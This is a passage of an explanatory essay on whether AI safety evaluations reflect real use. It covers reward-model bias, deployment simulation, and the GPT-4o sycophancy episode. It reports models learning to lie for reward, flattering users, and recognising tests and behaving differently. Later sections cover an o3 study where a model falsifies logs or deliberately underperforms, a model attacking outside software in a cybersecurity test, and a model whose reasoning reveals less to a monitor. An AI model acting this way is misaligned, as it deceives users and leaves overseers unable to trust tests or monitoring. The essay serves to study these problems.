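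*RM-Bench* (2024) tested whether nearly 40 reward models could recognise subtle differences in content despite differences in style. When style favoured the worse answer, even the best models scored near chance. A model that used only style would have been wrong nearly every time, so this result suggests that style and substance had roughly equal influence on these pairs. It is only weak evidence about current reward models, which have changed since 2024. Bias in a reward model matters more than bias in a filter in one respect, because developers use the reward model to train another model, which learns to exploit whatever earns a high score.

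Hollinsworth and colleagues' experiment shows how a classifier's mistakes can pass into a reward model and then into a language model. They simulated a cheap labeller who prefers convincing lies to the truth and an expensive one who prefers the truth. The expensive labeller judged only the answers that the lie-detecting probe had flagged. An honest answer was worth 1 point, an undetected lie 2 and a detected lie −1. The chance that the lie won a comparison with the honest answer was therefore

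undetected lie: e² / (e² + e¹) = 73%

detected lie: e⁻¹ / (e⁻¹ + e¹) = 12%

Each lie that the probe missed was therefore likely to become a training example in which a lie was preferred to the truth. Even when the probe caught 99% of lies in the labelling data, undetected lies made up 34% of answers from the smallest Llama model (1 billion parameters) after training, and 14% from the largest (405 billion). The larger models were also less deceptive before this final stage of training, which helps explain the difference.

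Style had an effect here too. After training, the smallest Qwen model began nearly all its answers with "Unfortunately", usually followed by words like "I must inform you". Many of these answers were truthful, but Hollinsworth and colleagues suspect that the model had learned an opening that earned a high reward whatever came after it. Confessions in the training data probably often begin this way, which would make the opening a good predictor of honesty until a model learns to use it every time.

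## Do benchmark results describe behaviour in live use?

A benchmark score can misrepresent how a language model behaves with its users for two reasons. The prompts may not represent what users type, which would make the measured failure rate wrong even if the model responded to prompts the same way in tests and in live use. The model may also detect that the prompts are a test and respond differently as a result.

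Suppose one request in 1,000 is difficult, in the sense that models often give a harmful answer to it, and two models fail at these rates:

| | Failures on ordinary requests | Failures on difficult requests | Failures per 100,000 requests in live use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.01% | 20% | 30 |
| Model B | 0.05% | 10% | 60 |

On a benchmark made up of difficult requests, model A fails 20% of the time and model B 10%, more than 100 times their live rates. B also ranks above A, although it fails twice as often in live use. A developer who knows how common difficult requests are can correct both errors by testing on ordinary requests too and weighting the results. But if A detects the benchmark and fails on only 5% of its difficult requests, the same weighting gives an estimate of 15 failures per 100,000 requests instead of 30, and the developer cannot tell from the scores that the estimate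 is wrong.

### A sepsis model in other hospitals

Medicine provides examples of the sampling problem in isolation, because a logistic regression cannot detect when it is being tested. One of the most widely used sepsis models comes from Epic, a health-record software company. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, the first version was a penalised regression with fixed coefficients, and it performed poorly in independent evaluations. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83.

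Differences between hospitals may not explain all of this spread. Many researchers score such models by each patient's highest prediction, and the Berlin data showed that this choice alone can change the AUC. *Transforming sepsis management* adds that the definition of sepsis and the share of sepsis cases in the data strongly influence the results.

In November 2022, Epic released a second version, an ensemble of decision trees trained on local data, so the training sample is closer to the patients the model is used on. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested it on 227,091 hospital stays in four American health systems and found AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92. These results may not be due to local training alone, since Epic also changed the type of model. Performance still varied considerably between institutions, precision was low and the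 model raised many alerts. The researchers therefore advise each hospital to run its own validation.

### Replaying real conversations

The developer of a language model can get closer to the population of use by testing a new model on conversations that people had with the old one. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI does this:

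1. Researchers draw user messages at random from recent conversations and keep each conversation up to that message.
2. The unreleased model writes the next response.
3. An automated audit looks for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has been tracking.
4. Another language model, with fixed instructions, counts each known kind of misbehaviour. These counts are the forecast.
5. After the release, the same grader counts misbehaviour in real traffic, and the researchers compare the rates.

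The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four GPT-5 models, from August 2025 to March 2026. Even this sample does not quite cover the full population, because it includes only users who let OpenAI use their conversations to improve its models and leaves out business customers, temporary chats and conversations with attached files.

The researchers compared the forecasts with OpenAI's existing test of difficult prompts, which come from real conversations in which models misbehaved. The table shows six kinds of disallowed output, with live rates and forecasts given per 100,000 responses.

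| Kind of output | Live rate, GPT-5.2 | Live rate, GPT-5.4 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Difficult prompts, GPT-5.2 | Difficult prompts, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 110.2 | 92.1 | 3.9% | 6.7% |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 63.4 | 36.5 | 19.0% | 21.0% |
| Violent wrongdoing | 24.9 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 2.1% | 2.9% |
| Hate | 17.8 | 39.0 | 25.1 | 2.1% | 5.7% |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 13.2 | 11.4 | 12.0 | 7.7% | 0.0% |
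| Extremism | 0.8 | 4.6 | 1.3 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

GPT-5.4 produced harassment about 330 times as often on the difficult prompts as in live use, and sexual content about 60 times as often. Because these ratios differ, no single factor would convert the test results into live rates. OpenAI does not present them as live rates, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that errors on such prompts "are not representative of average production traffic".

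The difficult prompts were much better at showing whether a problem had grown or shrunk than at estimating its rate. Across 27 comparisons between successive models, they gave the right direction 16 times and the simulation 20 times. In the 13 comparisons where the live rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, they were right 7 times and the simulation 12 times. But three of the 13 comparisons concern extremism, where no model failed any of the difficult prompts. The prompts therefore could not show a change, and all three counted as wrong. Without those three, the difficult prompts were right in 16 of 24 comparisons and the simulation in 17. A curated test can thus be hopeless for estimating rates and still be nearly as good as a representative one for comparing models, as long as some models fail some of its prompts.

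### How accurate the forecasts were

Across three releases and 20 kinds of misbehaviour, the forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the live rates, and the two had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Much of that correlation probably arises because some kinds of misbehaviour remain more common than others from one release to the next, a pattern that the previous model's live rates would also predict.

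The researchers tested this for GPT-5.4, fixing their final forecasts after its release but before looking at the live results. The simulation was more accurate than assuming no change in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was no better than that assumption's. It was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but a developer does not know in advance which categories those will be.

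The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the live rate was 35.2. To find the cause of such errors, the researchers also had GPT-5.4 regenerate responses in its own conversations. Differences between the simulated and real software contributed more to the errors than using conversations from the previous model did. With a perfect copy of the software, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

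Older public conversations were also useful for forecasting. WildChat is a collection of conversations that volunteers had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on it were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. They correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in 64% of comparisons, where guessing would get 50%. Outside researchers can therefore use public conversations to roughly check a company's claims.

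Random sampling cannot replace difficult tests for finding rare disasters. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. Williams and colleagues suggest over-representing risky conversations and then correcting for it, as medical researchers do when they weight a case-control sample. Neither approach would find a failure that appears only when a new model has abilities or tools that were unavailable in the old conversations.

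### An update that users liked

Representative prompts do not help if nobody measures the behaviour that goes wrong. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, one of ChatGPT's models, noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

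OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company tested a new model before releasing it. Scores on fixed sets of prompts generally looked good. The safety tests that could block a release concentrated on harm by malicious users. OpenAI also gave the model to a small number of users in an A/B test, and they seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off but did not explicitly report sycophancy, and no test in the release process measured it. OpenAI trusted the users' response and released the model.

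The people in the A/B test asked their own questions during ordinary use, so unrepresentative prompts probably don't explain its failure. The test measured approval through thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, and people may well approve of a model that agrees with them. The update had also introduced the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal in training, so the A/B test was a poor check on whatever those ratings left out.

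OpenAI is more cautious about the cause. Its early assessment was that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone may together have weakened the main reward signal that had limited sycophancy.

After the episode, OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking releases on qualitative evidence even when A/B results look good. An earlier OpenAI statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, promised more ways for users to try models and give feedback before release. But more ratings of the same kind might have favoured the update again. Replaying real conversations would have missed the problem too, unless the audit or the grader checked for sycophancy.

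### Can models recognise a test?

A model can behave differently in tests only if something in the input distinguishes them from ordinary use. Williams and colleagues used two methods to measure whether GPT-5.2 recognised tests. They asked it to classify transcripts as real use or tests, and had a monitor check whether its reasoning during a task mentioned that someone might be testing its alignment. The scheming tests in the table check for covert misbehaviour, and the reward-hacking tests check for attempts to game the scoring. SWE-Bench is a programming benchmark, and AIME is a mathematics competition.

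| Source of the transcripts | Classified as a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test |
|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.4% | 0.018% |
| Simulated deployment | 5.1% | 0.007% |
| Scheming tests | 99.99% | 26.8% |
| Reward-hacking tests | 100% | 1.2% |
| SWE-Bench | 100% | 0% |
| AIME | 99.9% | 0% |

GPT-5.2 could recognise nearly every test when asked, but otherwise it usually did not mention that it was being tested. The 26.8% figure comes almost entirely from one of the 15 scheming tests, which supplied about 6,000 of the 10,000 samples and had a rate of 44%. Eight of the other tests had a rate of zero.

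If one conversation in 1,000 were a test, about 98% of the conversations that GPT-5.2 called tests would be real. A model that became more careful whenever it called a conversation a test would also be more careful in about 5% of its real conversations.

The model's reasoning suggested that it relied mostly on obvious features of the format, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". Format can therefore serve as a shortcut, as the letters on the COVID-19 X-rays did.

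*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) examined this shortcut in 37 open-weight models. On transcripts from a 2025 study by Needham and colleagues, the best model separated tests from real use with an AUC of 0.71, compared with 0.82 for people in the original study. On another dataset, which includes test prompts and real requests in both benchmark and casual formats, the best AUC fell to 0.62. The AUC of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 0.64 to 0.49, because it classified almost everything in benchmark format as a test.

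Most of these models had 14 billion parameters or fewer, so the result may not apply to the largest current ones. Benchmark results could still be misleading if a model recognises only format, because benchmarks usually have that format. But a developer could remove this cue by rewriting the prompts.

Some training makes models mention tests more often. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) studied a stage of training for o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. The stage used reinforcement learning to improve the model's capabilities and included no alignment exercises. On alignment tests, the share of responses in which the model's reasoning mentioned an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6% during this stage. The share stayed at zero on capability tests, so the model had not begun to mention alignment tests everywhere.

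*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) looked for a distinction between tests and ordinary use in the activations of six smaller models. In the Olmo family, even the base model, which had not been trained as an assistant, represented this distinction, and training on example conversations strengthened it. The models' internal representations did not always match what they wrote, so counting explicit mentions of testing can miss some awareness.

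### Does recognition change behaviour?

A model's ability to recognise a test matters only if its behaviour relies on that recognition. Measuring this reliance requires changing the cues that suggest a test while keeping the request the same.

Nayan and colleagues gave 35 models 200 harmful requests, with and without an added sentence about the situation. On average, the models complied 18.0% of the time without the sentence, 13.2% when it said that a grader would assess the response, and 12.2% when it said that the situation was real. The researchers describe benchmark results as an optimistic limit on how safely a model behaves in use. These averages do not support that description, because the models were slightly safer when told that the situation was real than when told about a grader. However, a model may react differently when it is told about a test than when it works this out for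 itself.

A model's behaviour also seems to depend on *what* it thinks is being tested. In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, Zhuang and Aranguri (2026) generated 500 responses from Qwen3-32B to each of 55 harmful requests, chosen because they elicited the most mentions of testing.

| What the model's reasoning mentioned | Responses | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| No test | 17,889 | 34.7% |
| A test of its abilities | 2,863 | 42.6% |
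| A test of its safety | 3,008 | 79.8% |
| Both | 1,982 | 54.1% |
| A test of an unspecified kind | 1,103 | 77.2% |

Some requests may provoke both more refusals and more suspicion, so the table alone cannot show that suspicion causes refusal. Comparing responses to the same requests helps address this problem. In that comparison, the model complied 57% of the time when it mentioned a test of its abilities and 25% of the time when it mentioned a test of its safety.

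Zhuang and Aranguri also took reasoning that did not mention a test, replaced one sentence with a remark about being tested, and let the model continue. Compliance rates differed by 22 percentage points between a remark about following complex instructions and one about the ability to refuse. The paper concludes that remarks about abilities lead to fewer refusals, which fits the other data. The signs of the individual effects in its results section contradict this conclusion, apparently because the section labels refusals as compliance. The experiment compares different beliefs about a test, so it does not show how a model that suspects a test differs from one that does not.

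Qwen's suspicion that it was being tested was harder to remove. When the researchers cut the reasoning just before a remark about testing and let the model continue, it made the same kind of remark again 66% of the time. Zhuang and Aranguri report that in an earlier experiment on another model, Kimi K2.5, the sentence about testing did cause the change in compliance.

### Suppressing awareness inside the model

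Anthropic has tried to suppress models' awareness of being tested by *steering*, which means adding a chosen pattern of numbers to a model's activations while it runs. In the Claude Opus 4.6 system card, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, Anthropic reports that this modestly increased some kinds of misaligned behaviour, particularly cooperation with misuse and with harmful operator instructions, but had limited effects on other tests. Suppression sometimes raised the rate of misaligned responses in the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Hua in *Tim Hua's Shortform*.

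Anthropic offers two interpretations of the Opus result. The model may help with misuse more often in live use than the tests suggest. Or treating a request as a possible test may be part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case it would also treat a real criminal's request that way. Steering the model away from doing so would then make it less safe than it normally is, in tests or in live use.

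Zhuang and Aranguri also cite findings that the patterns suppressing awareness overlap with those representing a user's intentions, and that unrelated patterns can sometimes suppress awareness just as well. An increase in misbehaviour after steering may therefore have little to do with awareness. Applying unrelated patterns of the same strength and measuring misbehaviour again would be a useful control.

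A developer can also decline to rely on a test that the model recognises. Anthropic did not publish full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on scenarios involving blackmail, attempted murder and framing someone for a crime. According to the system card passage that Simon Willison quotes, the model often mentioned being tested, so Anthropic did not trust the results to represent how the model would behave in real situations of that kind.

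### When awareness accompanies misbehaviour

Models do not always behave better when they suspect a test. Schoen and Nitishinskaya use *metagaming* to mean reasoning about how someone might grade or monitor a task, whether or not the model believes it is being tested. In one scenario, o3 could give a safety board different answers from the ones it had submitted privately. Over the training stage, it reasoned more and more about oversight, but by the end it misbehaved about as often as at the start.

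The changes between the end of this stage and o3's release also do not fit a simple rule. In a test of whether the model would falsify a log, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% of responses and misbehaviour from 95.2% to 0.7%. In a test of deliberate underperformance, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5% and misbehaviour from 1.7% to 10.8%. The model had alignment training in between, which may have affected both, so these figures do not show that one change caused the other. Schoen and Nitishinskaya also cannot yet tell whether the model in the log test stopped metagaming or only stopped writing it down.

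A model can also look more dangerous than it is when it treats a test as a possible simulation. OpenAI describes an experiment on its GPT-6 Astra model by the UK's AI Security Institute, which simulated difficult cybersecurity challenges where internet access seemed to be on by accident. Astra attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled out using it. Its reasoning often mentioned that the environment might be a simulation.

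If Astra attacks only when it correctly believes the target is fake, the experiment overstates the danger. But OpenAI notes that in earlier incidents, other companies' models wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before exceeding their instructions. The institute is still investigating how much believing a target is fake affects Astra's behaviour.

### Comparing Astra with its predecessor

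OpenAI's comparison of Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol has many of these problems. In a test with very difficult hacking tasks, Sol attacked a planted target outside its assignment 55.4% of the time, and Astra never did. In another test, Sol tried to get around a warning or an access restriction in 64% of runs, and Astra did so in 19%. Astra did better in both, but the measured rate of going out of bounds depends heavily on the scenario, as Astra's zero on the planted target and the institute's 60 out of 499 show.

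Some of OpenAI's other tests give a newer model an advantage. One uses prompts that attackers designed to defeat earlier GPT models, so OpenAI expected those models to do badly. The same selection effect occurs when dataset builders keep only the examples that an existing model gets wrong.

OpenAI compared the models on ordinary work by having both continue the same 54,218 coding tasks from its own employees. A monitor flagged seriously misaligned behaviour in 34 of Astra's responses (0.063%) and 73 of Sol's (0.135%). The difference is unlikely to be due to sampling chance, and it is in the same direction as in the other tests, although the rates are far lower. OpenAI cautions that its employees' tasks differ from those of outside customers.

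Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of these tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. The simulation was therefore less convincing than the simulated ChatGPT conversations. When OpenAI kept only the tasks in which neither model's reasoning showed this awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, so explicit awareness does not explain its advantage.

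Unspoken awareness could still contribute to the drop in flags, and so could the monitor, which judged misalignment from the models' written reasoning. OpenAI found in separate tests that Astra's reasoning is less likely than Sol's to reveal misbehaviour, so Astra may have been flagged less partly because it is harder to monitor. Judging actions alone would avoid this problem for obviously destructive behaviour, but OpenAI warns that subtler misbehaviour can then look like an honest mistake.
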